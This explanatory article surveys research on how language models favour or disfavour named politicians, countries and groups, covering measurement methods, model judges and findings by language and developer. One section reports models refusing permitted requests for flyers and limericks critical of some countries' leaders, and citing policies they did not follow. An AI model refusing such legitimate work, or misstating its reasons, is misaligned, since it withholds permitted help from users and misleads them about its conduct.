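# How language models attach positive and negative valence to named people and groups

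## What does it mean for a language model to favour or disfavour a name?

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. People use these programs to describe public figures, sort news and comments, summarise documents and answer factual questions. Names appear in all of these tasks, and their associations can affect the result. Consider an invented example: "Angela Merkel promised to publish the report before the vote and never did." If Viktor Orbán's name replaces Merkel's, the broken promise is the same, but a model's response may change. When a user asks how badly the sentence reflects on its subject, the model may rate one leader more harshly. A summary may describe the lapse as a delay for one leader and a deception for the other. The response may also stay the same. Changing only the name in a text and recording how the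 output changes is called a name-substitution test, and researchers run it on similar sentences. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu, 2025) uses sentences that include a complaint that all Merkel has to offer Italy is words.

In psychology, valence is how positive or negative a feeling is. For a language model, it means how positive or negative an evaluation the model's output or internal state attaches to a name. An entity is whatever the name refers to, such as a person, group, country, party, religion or company. "The model favours this entity" means that the entity's valence is positive, or more positive than that of comparable entities. It implies nothing about wishes or loyalties. Most of the research concerns politicians and countries, and researchers know much less about private individuals and other kinds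 of groups.

### Tone, attitude, agreement and reputation

Four different properties can make a text look favourable or unfavourable to someone, and people often measure one while meaning another:

- The tone of a text is how cheerful or grim its language is overall, whoever it is about.
- Its attitude toward a target is whether it presents one particular entity as good or bad.
- Agreement with the target's politics is whether the model endorses the positions that the entity holds.
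- A factual report of reputation states what the entity has done, or how other people regard it, and can be true or false.

A sentence's tone can differ from the attitude it expresses toward a person or group. The political scientist Michael Burnham, in *Stance Detection* (2023), gives the example "So excited to see Trump out of the White House!", which is cheerful in tone but hostile to Trump. Saif Mohammad's survey *Sentiment Analysis* (2020) notes that someone who writes "Romney will be a terrible president" probably favours Barack Obama, whom the sentence doesn't name. When a party attacks a "devastating" policy, the negative word appears near the party's name but describes the policy. *Does Welsh media need a review?* (2026) had to guard against this confusion when counting biased mentions of Welsh parties.

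In *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019) introduced the term "regard" for the attitude a text conveys toward a demographic group, and tested how well tone could stand in for it. Annotators labelled 302 machine-written sentences for both. Tone and regard correlated at 0.95 in sentences about how others saw a person, but at 0.70 in sentences about a person's job, because job descriptions use neutral words that can still lower a reader's opinion, as in "worked as a pimp". Scores from an off-the-shelf tone analyser correlated with regard at only 0.54 in the job sentences.

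A sympathetic account of a persecuted group shows that all four properties can differ from one another. The Rohingya are a mostly Muslim minority whom Myanmar's army drove out of the country in large numbers in 2017. An honest description of them is grim in tone, but its attitude toward them can still be warm. It need not endorse the programme of any Rohingya political organisation, and it can accurately report that many people in Myanmar regard the Rohingya as foreigners without adopting that view.

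Chetvergov, Evseev and colleagues (2026) encountered this case in *VIBE*, where they had six models describe 2,613 entities and used further models to judge the descriptions. Their measures included a favourability score, which rates how positively a text presents an entity, and a target-directed valence score, which rates the attitude toward one named entity as opposed to the tone of the whole text. On a scale from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as neutral, descriptions of the Rohingya averaged 0.93 for favourability and 0.00 for target-directed valence. The Khmer Rouge also scored 0.00 for valence.

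Chetvergov and colleagues take the mismatch as a sign that a single favourability number misses the suffering in the text. That seems right, but the example also casts doubt on the valence score, which puts the Rohingya level with the Khmer Rouge. It has probably counted sorrow about what happened to a people as negative feeling toward them. A third score, dominance, which stands for power and control, separates the two groups in this data, at 0.00 for the Rohingya and 0.97 for the Khmer Rouge. So the label "target-directed" does not guarantee that a score measures attitude. The instructions to the judge have to separate an entity's circumstances from the writer's opinion of it. *Elite Polarization in European Parliamentary Speeches* (2025) reports that language models can make this distinction.

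The valence of a whole text is usually close to its valence toward the target. Across 15,626 short evaluative answers, the two differed by less than 0.1 on average. The large gaps came from particular subjects, such as racism and anti-Judaism, where some answers differed by 0.7 or more.

Agreement can also be confused with favour, since a model's output can reject a politician's policies and still describe the politician fairly. For *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) collected 4,600 posts by about 200 politicians in 23 countries and recorded how nine models responded. Five of their seven prompts ask about alignment, favourability, compatibility, agreement and support, which the researchers treat as five wordings of one question. That is defensible for finding out which positions models endorse, but it reveals little about how models treat names. Most of the models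 supported posts from Ukrainian political groups and opposed posts from Russia's ruling party, and the content of the posts could fully explain this difference.

Isolating the effect of a name requires keeping the post fixed. *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026) does this by having models play assigned personas and react to the same posts, shown either with no author or under the name of one of three Spanish party leaders. A score of zero means that favourable and unfavourable reactions balance.

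| Posts | No author | Sánchez | Feijóo | Abascal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All topics | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Household costs | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Corruption | −0.04 | −0.34 | −0.30 | −0.31 |

Every name lowers the average, and Abascal's lowers it most overall. On corruption, the three names lower it by about the same amount, so part of the effect seems to apply to party leaders in general, perhaps because politicians who denounce corruption invite suspicion. These results may not hold without the personas, since a model playing a sceptical voter may react to a name differently than it would with no role. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) similarly compares how a model votes on the same parliamentary motion with and without a party's name attached. Shifts against a party were stronger and more consistent than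 shifts in its favour.

Reputation is the hardest of the four to keep separate, because a true statement can be damaging. In *A Practical Guide to Sentiment Annotation*, Mohammad (2016) gives a questionnaire that asks human annotators about the speaker's emotional state, the speaker's attitude to the target, and how most people see the target. For "Hillary has to answer for Benghazi", the speaker is negative and public opinion is divided. A simpler version tells annotators to disregard whether they agree with the speaker. The four-way separation is therefore about ten years old, but researchers have often not kept to it in later measurements.

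*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) allows for unpleasant facts by scoring a model's text for negative regard and subtracting the score of a Wikipedia reference on the same subject, so that a grim history does not count as the model's bias. This makes Wikipedia the standard of fairness, which is open to dispute. The method also doesn't determine which of several true facts a description should lead with. For example, Philipp Lenard was a Nobel Prize-winning physicist and a committed Nazi. In Chetvergov and colleagues' results, an English description of him by the model Ministral had a valence of 0.10 and a Russian one by YandexGPT had a valence of 1.00. Every sentence in both could be accurate, but the English text focused on his Nazism and the Russian text on his physics.

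### What a sentiment label picks up

Much of the measurement in this field is called sentiment analysis, a term that has never had one agreed meaning. The survey *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) still describes the goal as finding a writer's "attitude or emotional tone", which are two different things.

Burnham (2024), in *What is Sentiment Meant to Mean to Language Models?*, tested how models interpret "sentiment" when the prompt doesn't define it. GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3 8B, all since superseded, classified the same tweets three times: once for "sentiment", once for emotional valence (the emotional tone of the text, a narrower sense of "valence" than the one above) and once for stance, meaning opinion about the target. One set held 2,390 tweets about politicians that people had already labelled as supportive, opposed or neither. The "sentiment"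 labels followed emotional tone much more closely than opinion, and as a measure of opinion they were right about two-thirds of the time at most. Asking for stance directly worked far better with the two larger models. On a second set of 2,000 tweets, which people had labelled for emotional tone, asking for tone worked slightly better than asking for "sentiment". Newer models may handle the word differently, but researchers can easily avoid the ambiguity by specifying tone or stance in the prompt.

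The evidence for an attitude towards a name may lie outside the mentions of that name. In *Entity-Level Sentiment*, Rønningstad, Klinger and colleagues (2024) studied 412 Norwegian newspaper reviews mentioning 2,479 people and organisations. Annotators judged what each review as a whole conveyed about each entity and marked every sentence that contributed. Only 36.7% of the positive and negative marks were on mentions of the entity's name. Another 11.5% were on stand-ins such as "the band", and 34.8% were on something related to the entity, as a film is to its director or a band to its singer. The rest were on sentences with no such link. Averaging only the marks on name mentions made 271 of 1,073 entities neutral, although the review as a whole was positive or negative about them.

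Reviews are an extreme case, since praise for a film is nearly always praise for somebody, and political news may spread its judgements less widely through the text. But the finding is a reason to be wary of methods that score only the sentence containing the name. GPT-4, given the whole review, matched the human label for 73.3% of the entities in the test set. Rønningstad, Klinger and colleagues (2026), in *Entity-Level Sentiment Analysis with Sentence Relevance Detection*, have since improved on earlier results by training models specifically for the task.

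Human readers also bring valence to a name. The guidelines for the 2024 project required annotators to treat bare facts as neutral, so a statement that an album sold 22 million copies didn't count as praise for the band. Annotators still tended to disagree when a review mentioned, without comment, someone whom most people consider good or bad, because some of them read the person's reputation into the sentence. The project leader overruled those annotators and marked these cases neutral.

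### Where a valence could sit inside a model

Developers first train a model to predict what comes next in a huge body of text, most of it written by people. The resulting base model can continue any document but does not yet behave as an assistant. In post-training, developers train it further on examples and ratings of good answers until it responds to users helpfully. The model could acquire a valence towards a name at either stage. If most text about a politician is hostile, hostile continuations are often the correct prediction. During post-training, raters may reward some ways of writing about that politician and penalise others. The first route may have a human counterpart in evaluative conditioning, in which people come to like or dislike a thing after seeing it paired with something pleasant or unpleasant.

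A language model turns each piece of text into a list of numbers, or vector, which it recomputes at each of its layers. These vectors are its activations. A direction is a line in the space of activations along which some property varies. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) computed directions for emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. For each emotion, they averaged the activations over its stories and subtracted the average across all emotions. After some cleaning, this gave them a direction for that emotion.

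A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property off the activations. In the simplest case, with *h* for the activation vector and *d* for a direction of length one, the probe computes the product *h · d*, and a high value means that the property is strongly present. In steering, researchers replace *h* with *h + αd*, where *α* sets the strength, and check whether the output changes. Ablation removes the part of *h* that lies along *d*. A probe can pick up information that the model computes but never uses, whereas steering tests whether a direction can change what the model does.

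Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose between pairs of activities and turned the choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Readings of the "blissful" probe correlated with those scores at 0.71. Adding the "blissful" direction while the model processed an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" direction lowered it by 303. The experiment tested how emotion directions affect preferences between activities, so it doesn't show whether anything similar carries the valence of a name.

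Valence in a model's output is not evidence that the model has feelings, because a program that predicts human text well will reproduce the evaluations in that text whether or not it feels anything. Finding a direction for valence inside the model is not evidence of feelings either. Sofroniew and colleagues state that their emotion representations do not imply subjective experience, and Chetvergov and colleagues present their scores only as properties of generated text.

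### When the learned expectation is true

A name's valence can reflect what the person did. *Combining Objective and Subjective Perspectives for Political News Understanding* (2024) ranked politicians by how favourably French news wrote about them between 2016 and 2022. Near the bottom were figures from prominent scandals, such as Claude Guéant and Patrick Balkany, the authoritarian Alexander Lukashenko, and leaders the study classes as populist, such as Donald Trump and Viktor Orbán. A model trained on such coverage would learn to predict bad news after these names. Some of that tendency reflects what the people did and some may reflect what French journalists thought of them, but an average score cannot separate the two.

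Treating entities differently is sometimes correct. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, point out that the American military draft applies to men and not to women, so a model that gives the same answer for both is wrong. They distinguish questions that depend on facts, on values and on mere association, since each needs a different remedy, and they found that existing methods for reducing bias may backfire where a difference matters. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) suggests that models may fall back on equal treatment as an easy rule, which would explain why they do badly on such questions. Prompting models to identify the relevant difference before deciding improved the results across ten models. Both studies concern social groups, and politicians may differ, but whether different treatment is a fault still depends on the task.

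Suppose a model has correctly learned that one of two leaders breaks promises more often. If a user asks how likely that leader is to keep the next promise, the model should use the leader's record to answer. A neutral profile of the leader is harder to write, because neutrality and accuracy may conflict. But if the user asks whether "promised to publish the report before the vote and never did" describes a broken promise, the answer should be the same for Merkel and Orbán, regardless of their records.

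## How favourably do models describe named people and groups, and how is that measured?

Several studies measure how favourably a model treats someone with a describe-then-rate method, in which a model writes a plain description of the person and the same model or another one rates how favourable the description is. They use this method instead of asking for the model's opinion because models often decline to give one, and the answers they do give can change with small changes in wording. Someone curious about a politician will also more often ask who the politician is than what the model thinks of them.

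### Describe first, then rate

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, applied this method to 19 models and 3,991 people in the six official languages of the United Nations. The journal *npj Artificial Intelligence* published the study in 2026.

The people came from Pantheon, a database of about 89,000 notable people built from Wikipedia. The researchers selected those who were born after 1850, lived past 1920 and had a Wikipedia summary in all six languages. From these, they kept every social activist, diplomat and political scientist, but set a modest popularity threshold for politicians and soldiers and a higher one for people in less political occupations. They call everyone on the list a "political person", including people in less political occupations, such as the footballer Romelu Lukaku.

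For each person, the procedure has four steps:

1. The researchers ask the model to describe the person, with a request such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden" and no further instructions.
2. They open a new conversation with the same model, paste in the description and say that someone wrote it.
3. They ask what the writer probably thinks of Snowden, and allow five answers from "very negative" to "very positive".
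4. They convert the answer to a number: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's description of Edward Snowden covered the leaked documents, the espionage charges and his life in Russia, and mentioned that some people see him as a hero and others as a traitor. The model then rated this description neutral.

Buyl and colleagues chose this procedure after testing alternatives with 200 people as test cases. Models often refused when asked to assess someone morally. They refused to rate a description much less often when it was presented in a new conversation as the work of an unnamed writer. But each model both writes and rates the descriptions, so a difference between two models' scores can come from either step.

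The researchers also had GPT-4o compare each description with the person's Wikipedia summary, to catch refusals and mistaken identity. Baichuan 2, for instance, confused Dmitry Pavlov with Ivan Pavlov, the physiologist known for his work with dogs. This check removed 14.26% of the 307,307 responses. After two smaller filters, 257,417 responses about 3,978 people remained.

To look for patterns, the researchers grouped people by 61 tags, such as support for the European Union or involvement in corruption. GPT-4 assigned the tags using only English Wikipedia summaries, so the tags may reflect an English-language view of who counts as corrupt or peaceful.

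### Differences by language, region and developer

Ratings clearly varied with the language of the request. In Chinese, models rated supporters of the Chinese state relatively highly and its critics very low. In Russian, they gave relatively high ratings to critics of the West, and in Arabic, to advocates of free markets. Results in English, French and Spanish were similar, with higher ratings for people associated with human rights, equality, minority groups and environmentalism.

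Grouping the models by where their developers are based gave broadly similar results. Western models favoured people associated with human rights and equality, and Chinese models were especially critical of China's critics. The models from Arab countries differed most from the rest, but there were only two, Jais and Silma. Both were among the smaller models in the study, so limited ability may explain part of the difference. Region and language also overlap in this comparison, because each region's average covers every language its models ran in, and most of the Chinese, Russian and Arab models ran only in English and their home language.

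Ratings differed most when models answered in the main language of their own region. American models answering in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists much higher than Chinese models answering in Chinese did. The Chinese models gave higher ratings to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders, with a few exceptions.

Models from the same country also differed. Among American models answering in English, Google's Gemini rated people associated with progressive causes more highly, while xAI's Grok favoured people associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were closer to Grok, and Meta's were closer to Gemini. In China, Baidu's model favoured people associated with central planning, and Alibaba's favoured those associated with sustainability and disadvantaged groups. Buyl and colleagues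 suggest that Baidu designed its model for the domestic market and Alibaba for international users, but they did not investigate the causes.

All of these differences are relative. The absolute scores are harder to compare because ratings were higher overall in Arabic and Chinese than in the other languages, and lowest in Russian. The list of people may explain this, or the models may have learned a pattern seen in surveys, where respondents in some cultures give more agreeable answers. Subtracting each language's average would not fix the problem, because the scale has a maximum. Every model in every language gave the highest rating to Nicholas Winton, who helped Jewish children escape the Nazis, so subtracting different averages would make the languages appear to disagree about him.

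The researchers collected these responses in November and December 2024 from models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 1.5, which developers have since replaced several times. The findings about individual companies describe those older models, and Gemini and Grok may no longer differ in the same way.

### Adding intensity and power

The VIBE benchmark, which Chetvergov and colleagues released in August 2026, extends the method beyond politicians. It covers 2,613 entities of 13 kinds, including 448 political figures, 200 countries, 200 social groups and 92 religions. The researchers drew them from Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, and deliberately favoured contested subjects. They tested six fairly small models (GigaChat, YandexGPT, Ministral, Gemma 4, Granite and Qwen 3.6), so the results may not carry over to the leading models.

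The main experiment asked each model for a short evaluative statement about each entity, and a second experiment asked for a neutral description. A separate model then scored the text from 0 to 1 for valence (negative to positive), arousal (calm to agitated) and dominance (helpless to powerful). William Shakespeare scored 1.00 for valence, 0.10 for arousal and 1.00 for dominance. The Eastern Front of the Second World War scored 0.01, 0.99 and 0.50.

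The extra scales distinguish entities that have the same favourability score. In the neutral descriptions, the Mongol invasions and the Nakba, the mass displacement of Palestinians around 1948, both had a favourability of 0.50. The description of the invasions, which is about conquerors, scored 0.99 for dominance, while the description of the Nakba, which is about people driven from their homes, scored 0.03.

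For 15,626 of the evaluative statements, the same judge scored each text twice. The first time, it rated the whole text without knowing whom the text was meant to describe. The second time, it rated only the feeling expressed toward the named entity. The researchers treated each set of three scores as a point in space and measured the distance between the two points:

distance = √(ΔV² + ΔA² + ΔD²)

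Here ΔV, ΔA and ΔD are the differences in valence, arousal and dominance. The average distance was 0.240. Valence and arousal each changed by about 0.09 on average, and dominance changed by 0.17.

Dominance scores depend heavily on the target. An account of the Rohingya, for example, describes both a powerful army and powerless refugees, so a judge must know that the refugees are the target to give the dominance score of 0.00 that the Rohingya received.

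### How much the request matters

Chetvergov and colleagues also changed the circumstances of the request and measured how far the average scores moved. Placing the request in a different situation, such as an angry exchange or breaking news, moved them by 0.342 on average. Changing the type of task moved them by 0.151, and using extended role-play moved them by 0.085. Changing the topic of the surrounding dialogue or the language of the request moved them by only about 0.03.

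Some individual shifts were as large as the scale allows. Gemma 4's text about the racing driver Ayrton Senna scored 0.00 for valence in a hostile, angry situation and 1.00 in a breaking-news situation, so the valence had little to do with Senna. A hostile prompt is an extreme case, but the result means a favourability score has little meaning unless the researchers also publish the exact prompt.

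According to the researchers, the kind of change made to the request explained 14.1% of the variation in how far the scores moved, while the choice of model explained 1.0%. This means that the six models' scores were about equally easy to move, but the models could still disagree with one another about an entity. The researchers measured that disagreement more directly by splitting the models into two groups of three and comparing the groups' average scores. The typical entity's profile differed by 0.134 between the groups, well below the 0.342 for situations. Averaging hides some disagreement between individual models, but the framing of the request probably does matter more than the choice among these six.

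The small effect of language in VIBE and the clear differences between languages found by Buyl and colleagues can both be true, because VIBE's figure is an average over many entities. If a switch to Chinese lowers the scores of Hong Kong activists and raises those of Communist Party leaders, the average barely changes. The two studies also differ on which languages are most positive. In VIBE, where the same judge scored texts in all languages, English had the highest average valence, at 0.675, and Spanish the lowest, at 0.640. The higher overall ratings that Buyl's team found in Arabic and Chinese may therefore come partly from how models score texts in those languages.

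### Politicians by party and by form of government

*Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) compared how favourably language models describe left-of-centre and right-of-centre politicians and journalists. The 290 figures were mostly American, with some leaders of other Western countries. For each figure, Rozado gave 20 conversational models 15 requests drawn at random from a set of neutral ones, such as a request for the most important facts about that person. Then gpt-4o-mini scored each answer's sentiment toward the figure as −1, 0 or 1.

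On average, the models wrote more positively about left-of-centre figures. Their text about right-of-centre figures also seemed to vary more, so a few very negative descriptions may account for part of the gap. Developers had trained one model to lean left and another to lean right, and both gave results that matched their training, which suggests that the method can detect a slant. The same asymmetry was much weaker in base models.

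Rozado also combined this measure with three others to rank models by overall political bias. Google's Gemini 1.5 models ranked as the most left-leaning and Grok as one of the least, which is consistent with the results of Buyl and colleagues. The two studies agree less on GPT-4o, which Rozado ranked among the most left-leaning models and Buyl's team found closer to Grok. They used different people, tasks and judges, so it isn't clear which result to prefer.

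In *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2026) asked eight models 39 questions about each of the leaders of 197 states, without asking for a description first. They adapted the questions from opinion surveys such as those of the Pew Research Center. The questions cover approval, policies, feelings, personal traits (such as whether the leader can get things done) and the country's future. The researchers rescaled the answers from −1 (unfavourable) to +1 (favourable) and averaged them for each leader. They used a standard political science dataset to classify countries as democratic or authoritarian. The table leaves out Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3 Beta because their frequent refusals make their scores less informative.

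| Model | English, authoritarian leaders | English, democratic leaders | Mandarin, authoritarian leaders | Mandarin, democratic leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.03 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.15 | −0.01 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.08 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Ministral-8B | −0.21 | −0.02 | 0.28 | 0.31 |

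In English, all six models scored democratic leaders higher than authoritarian ones, by a modest 0.14 to 0.19 on a two-point scale. The difference was as clear in the Chinese models, DeepSeek and Qwen, as in the others. In Mandarin, every model scored authoritarian leaders higher than it did in English, and the gap between the two groups narrowed for all but Gemini. A general rise in scores explains part of this change, but not the narrower gap. Ministral's scores for both groups, for example, rose sharply in Mandarin, which may again reflect a tendency to give more agreeable answers in that language.

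Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also asked the models to name role models for 222 nationalities. In English, 38% of the names were political figures, and 36% of those counted as authoritarian. In Mandarin, the figures were 45% and 42%. The names included Fidel Castro and Bashar al-Assad. The researchers point out that the models often seem to treat "role model" as meaning "historically important person", so naming someone does not necessarily express approval. When they defined the term as someone with a good influence, the share of authoritarian names fell, but not to zero. The models also have fewer democratic politicians to choose from when a country has had few democratic leaders.

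A smaller study, *Do language models favor their home countries?* (2025), asked four models to rate six leaders from 1 to 5 on the economy, international relations, human rights and the environment. All four rated Emmanuel Macron, Joe Biden and Volodymyr Zelenskyy positively overall, and Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump negatively. The evidence for home-country favouritism was mixed. DeepSeek, the Chinese model, rated Xi Jinping positively and the three Western models did not, but DeepSeek rated Macron higher than Xi and put Xi slightly below neutral on human rights. Mistral, the French model, showed no special favour toward Macron. DeepSeek rated Xi and China higher in Chinese than in English. In its written reasoning, it routinely mentioned avoiding sensitive topics such as Taiwan and Xinjiang, although its final answers did not bring them up.

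### Do chatbots criticise Western leaders more?

These results seem to clash with a July 2026 Euronews story, *AI chatbots more likely to criticise Western leaders than authoritarian ones*. The story is based on the Oversight Board's study *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). The Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post on its platforms.

The Board tested ten models in March 2026, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. It chose five places that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). In each place it chose four targets: a high office, a named person, a governing institution or ruling party, and the government in general. The Board asked the models for a protest flyer and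 a satirical limerick about each target, asked three yes-or-no questions about it, and made two further requests involving violence.

The main finding is that the models refused 34% of requests for flyers and limericks when the target was in a restrictive place and 14% when it was in a permissive one. As an example, AP's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports that Claude wrote pamphlets against Donald Trump and King Charles III but declined to write them against Thailand's king, Saudi Arabia's crown prince or China's leader.

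The headline is only partly right. When users asked for criticism of authorities, the models produced less of it for restrictive countries. But the Board measured refusals, not how harsh or friendly the text was. The permissive group included Japan and Taiwan, so the comparison was not between Western and other leaders. The Board also combined results for named leaders with those for offices, institutions and governments, so the figures are not specific to leaders.

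The opinion questions produced the opposite pattern. When the models gave a yes-or-no answer, they were more likely to recommend supporting governments in the permissive places, often citing democratic values. They were also more likely to advise against joining protests in the restrictive places, but they usually cited danger to the protester. Together, the answers suggest that a model can have a negative valence toward a government and still refuse to write a flyer against it.

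Studies of tone that discard refusals miss differences in how often models refuse requests about different people and groups. Buyl and colleagues removed refusals, including YandexGPT's reply in Russian to the request about Hunter Biden, which only pointed to a web search. If models often refuse to criticise a government, discarding those refusals could make it look as if they treat that government no better than others. To see how models treat a contested figure, researchers need to report the refusal rate alongside the average rating.

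The reasons models gave for refusing do little to explain the refusals. Some models cited a general policy against criticising named world leaders but criticised Trump or King Charles on request. The Oversight Board says that its small set of prompts cannot establish how any particular model behaves or what causes the difference.

### Religions, nationalities and other groups

There is much less evidence on groups than on politicians. VIBE has the widest coverage, but Chetvergov and colleagues advise against publishing rankings of individual entities, partly because others could misuse them as political labels. Their paper therefore gives little evidence on whether models describe one religion more favourably than another. It does report that shifts between request conditions differed most from model to model for social groups and religions.

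The clearest group result is that the models' evaluative statements had an average valence of 0.77 for 1,147 Western entities and 0.60 for 641 non-Western ones. Non-Western entities also scored lower on dominance, and the models disagreed more about them. The researchers treat this as a sign of possible cultural bias. It could be, but they did not match the two groups by kind of entity. If the Western list contains more artists and inventors and the non-Western list contains more wars and massacres, the same gap would appear even if the descriptions were fair. Comparing similar entities, such as countries with countries, would be more informative.

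*Do language models favor their home countries?* reports four models' direct ratings of countries and international organisations. All four rated Russia and China lowest. DeepSeek rated both higher than the Western models did, but it rated Taiwan and Japan highest, so simple loyalty to the Chinese government is unlikely to explain its ratings. Because these are ratings of states, they do not establish how models describe Russian or Chinese people.

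A group's valence score can vary widely between models. In neutral descriptions of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China, Gemma 4's text scored 0.00 and Granite's scored 0.10, while text from GigaChat, a model from the Russian bank Sberbank, scored 0.70. GigaChat's high score could reflect warmth towards the Uyghurs, or it could reflect less discussion of persecution, which would make the text calmer and more cheerful. Its text did score much lower on arousal than the other two, which fits the second explanation, but distinguishing between them requires checking what each description left out.

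### When one model judges another

Most of these measurements use a model to read and score the text. Human raters are slow and expensive, and Chetvergov and colleagues found that averaging dictionary ratings of the words in a text correlated with their model judge at only about 0.60 on valence. But model judges also make errors, some of which are hard to detect.

To check their judge, the researchers had people read descriptions of 325 entities, with four readers for each. Readers chose up to three emotions that the text expressed toward the entity, and the researchers converted these into scores. A correlation of 1 would mean that the readers' scores and the judge's ranked the entities in the same order.

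| Comparison | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person with another | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Model judge with the average of four people | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| One model judge with another | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

The valence scores look reliable, and the other two look less reliable. Averaging four people cancels much of their individual noise, so almost any competent judge will agree better with the average than two individuals agree with each other. The higher correlations in the table's second row therefore don't show that the model judge is better than a person.

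Disagreement between judges can greatly change a result. Chetvergov and colleagues report that about 42% of texts with neutral favourability still carried strong intensity or extreme power, but the share fell to 0.7% when they required a second judge to confirm this. The two judges apparently interpreted power differently in otherwise neutral texts. The 42% figure is therefore better treated as one judge's rating than as an established property of the texts.

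Agreement with human readers is also limited evidence that the model judge is accurate. The readers picked emotions, and a reader who picks "sadness" for a sympathetic text about the Rohingya records a low valence. The model judge may make the same mistake, and then the two will agree. The correlation across 325 entities can also be high despite serious errors about a few of them, and a bias toward particular names would appear as errors of this kind.

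Models that judge their own work raise a further concern. The main study avoided this by having Gemma score Qwen's texts and Qwen score all the other models' texts. But the human check tested Qwen's scores of its own texts, which the main results don't use. This is less of a concern for valence, because the second judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed closely with the first.

A judge can also rate a text differently because of the name in it. In Rozado's study, the judge, gpt-4o-mini, could see whom each text was about. If it rates the same bland sentence slightly more negatively when the subject is a Republican, all 20 models will seem to lean left, and averaging more answers will not remove the error. Rozado's result may well be correct, since the measures that did not rely on a judge's view of names pointed in the same direction. A good way to check the judge for this bias would be to give it identical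 texts in which only the names differ.

Judges are more reliable on narrower questions. The Oversight Board's automatic classifier, which only had to decide whether a model had complied with a request, matched human decisions 97% of the time on new examples. It is usually obvious whether a limerick about a king contains any criticism, but careful readers disagree about how warmly a biography treats him.

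### Tone without a standard of accuracy

Measuring the tone of a description, even perfectly, does not show how favourable the description should be. The six models in the table of leaders scored democratic leaders about 0.14 to 0.19 higher than authoritarian ones in English. That gap might be too large, or it might be too small given how some of those leaders govern. The study cannot settle this because it has no independent measure of the leaders' records. The same is true of the gap between American politicians of the left and the right, and people would also disagree about those politicians' records.

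Buyl and colleagues do not claim to measure bias in this sense, since they doubt that a neutral standard exists. They also made their check against Wikipedia deliberately loose. The judge had to decide whether two texts "vaguely" concerned the same person, ignoring mismatched dates and places. A description with an invented achievement or a missing criminal conviction could therefore pass, and the error would appear only as a more favourable score.

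Treating a low valence score as a fault can make a model's descriptions worse. To illustrate how a company might use VIBE, Chetvergov and colleagues imagine an audit of educational texts. The audit rejects the description of Philipp Lenard that focused on his Nazism because its valence is only 0.10. But a school could have good reasons to want that description, and an audit that rewarded higher valence would push the model toward the one about his physics.

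In a more useful audit, people would first record which claims in each description are false and which important facts are missing, then compare tone only among descriptions that are equally accurate and complete. Two such descriptions of Lenard could still use different adjectives, and that difference would be better evidence of the model's valence than the total score is. None of the studies here did this, probably because it takes far more work than having a model assign a score. People could also still disagree about which facts are important.

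## Does a name change a judgement when the text already settles the answer?

When a text contains everything needed for the answer, a classification task can give clearer evidence of a mistake than the tone of a description does. Suppose a sentence reports that a country announced an ambitious policy plan and that its funding claims collapsed when partners asked for proof. A model asked to label this action "credible" or "not credible" should choose "not credible" whether the country is Sweden or Algeria, and if the label changes with the country, the name has caused a mistake.

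The largest name-substitution test so far uses sentences of this kind. In *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) had GPT-5.1 write about 1,000 sentence templates for each of twelve tasks, with an X in place of the name. They specified the label each sentence should imply and told GPT-5.1 to leave out real places, events and cultural details so that any name would fit. They then replaced X with each name and recorded how models labelled the resulting sentences.

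### From label probabilities to a score

A model gives every possible label a probability before it picks one, and the researchers used these probabilities as well as the final choice. Each label has a weight, which is higher for more favourable labels. In the sentiment task, "positive" has a weight of 3, "neutral" 2 and "negative" 1. The raw score of a name *e* in a template *t* is the expected weight:

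s(e, t) = Σ w(label) × P(label | t, e)

If a model gives "negative" a probability of 0.75, "neutral" 0.20 and "positive" 0.05, the raw score is 0.75 × 1 + 0.20 × 2 + 0.05 × 3 = 1.30.

Some templates are much grimmer than others, so raw scores from different templates are not comparable. The researchers therefore standardise each score against all the other names in the same template:

δ(e, t) = (s(e, t) − μ(t)) / σ(t)

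Here μ(t) and σ(t) are the mean and standard deviation of all the names' scores in that template. Averaging δ over a task's templates gives the name's score for that task, and averaging those scores over tasks gives its overall score. A positive score means the name tends to get more favourable labels than the average name on the list.

An invented example shows what standardising does. Four names go into the same clearly negative sentence. The weights here are +1, 0 and −1, which is the original scale shifted down by two to make the numbers easier to read. The shift doesn't change the standardised scores.

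| Name | Raw score | Standardised score |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.96 | −1.14 |
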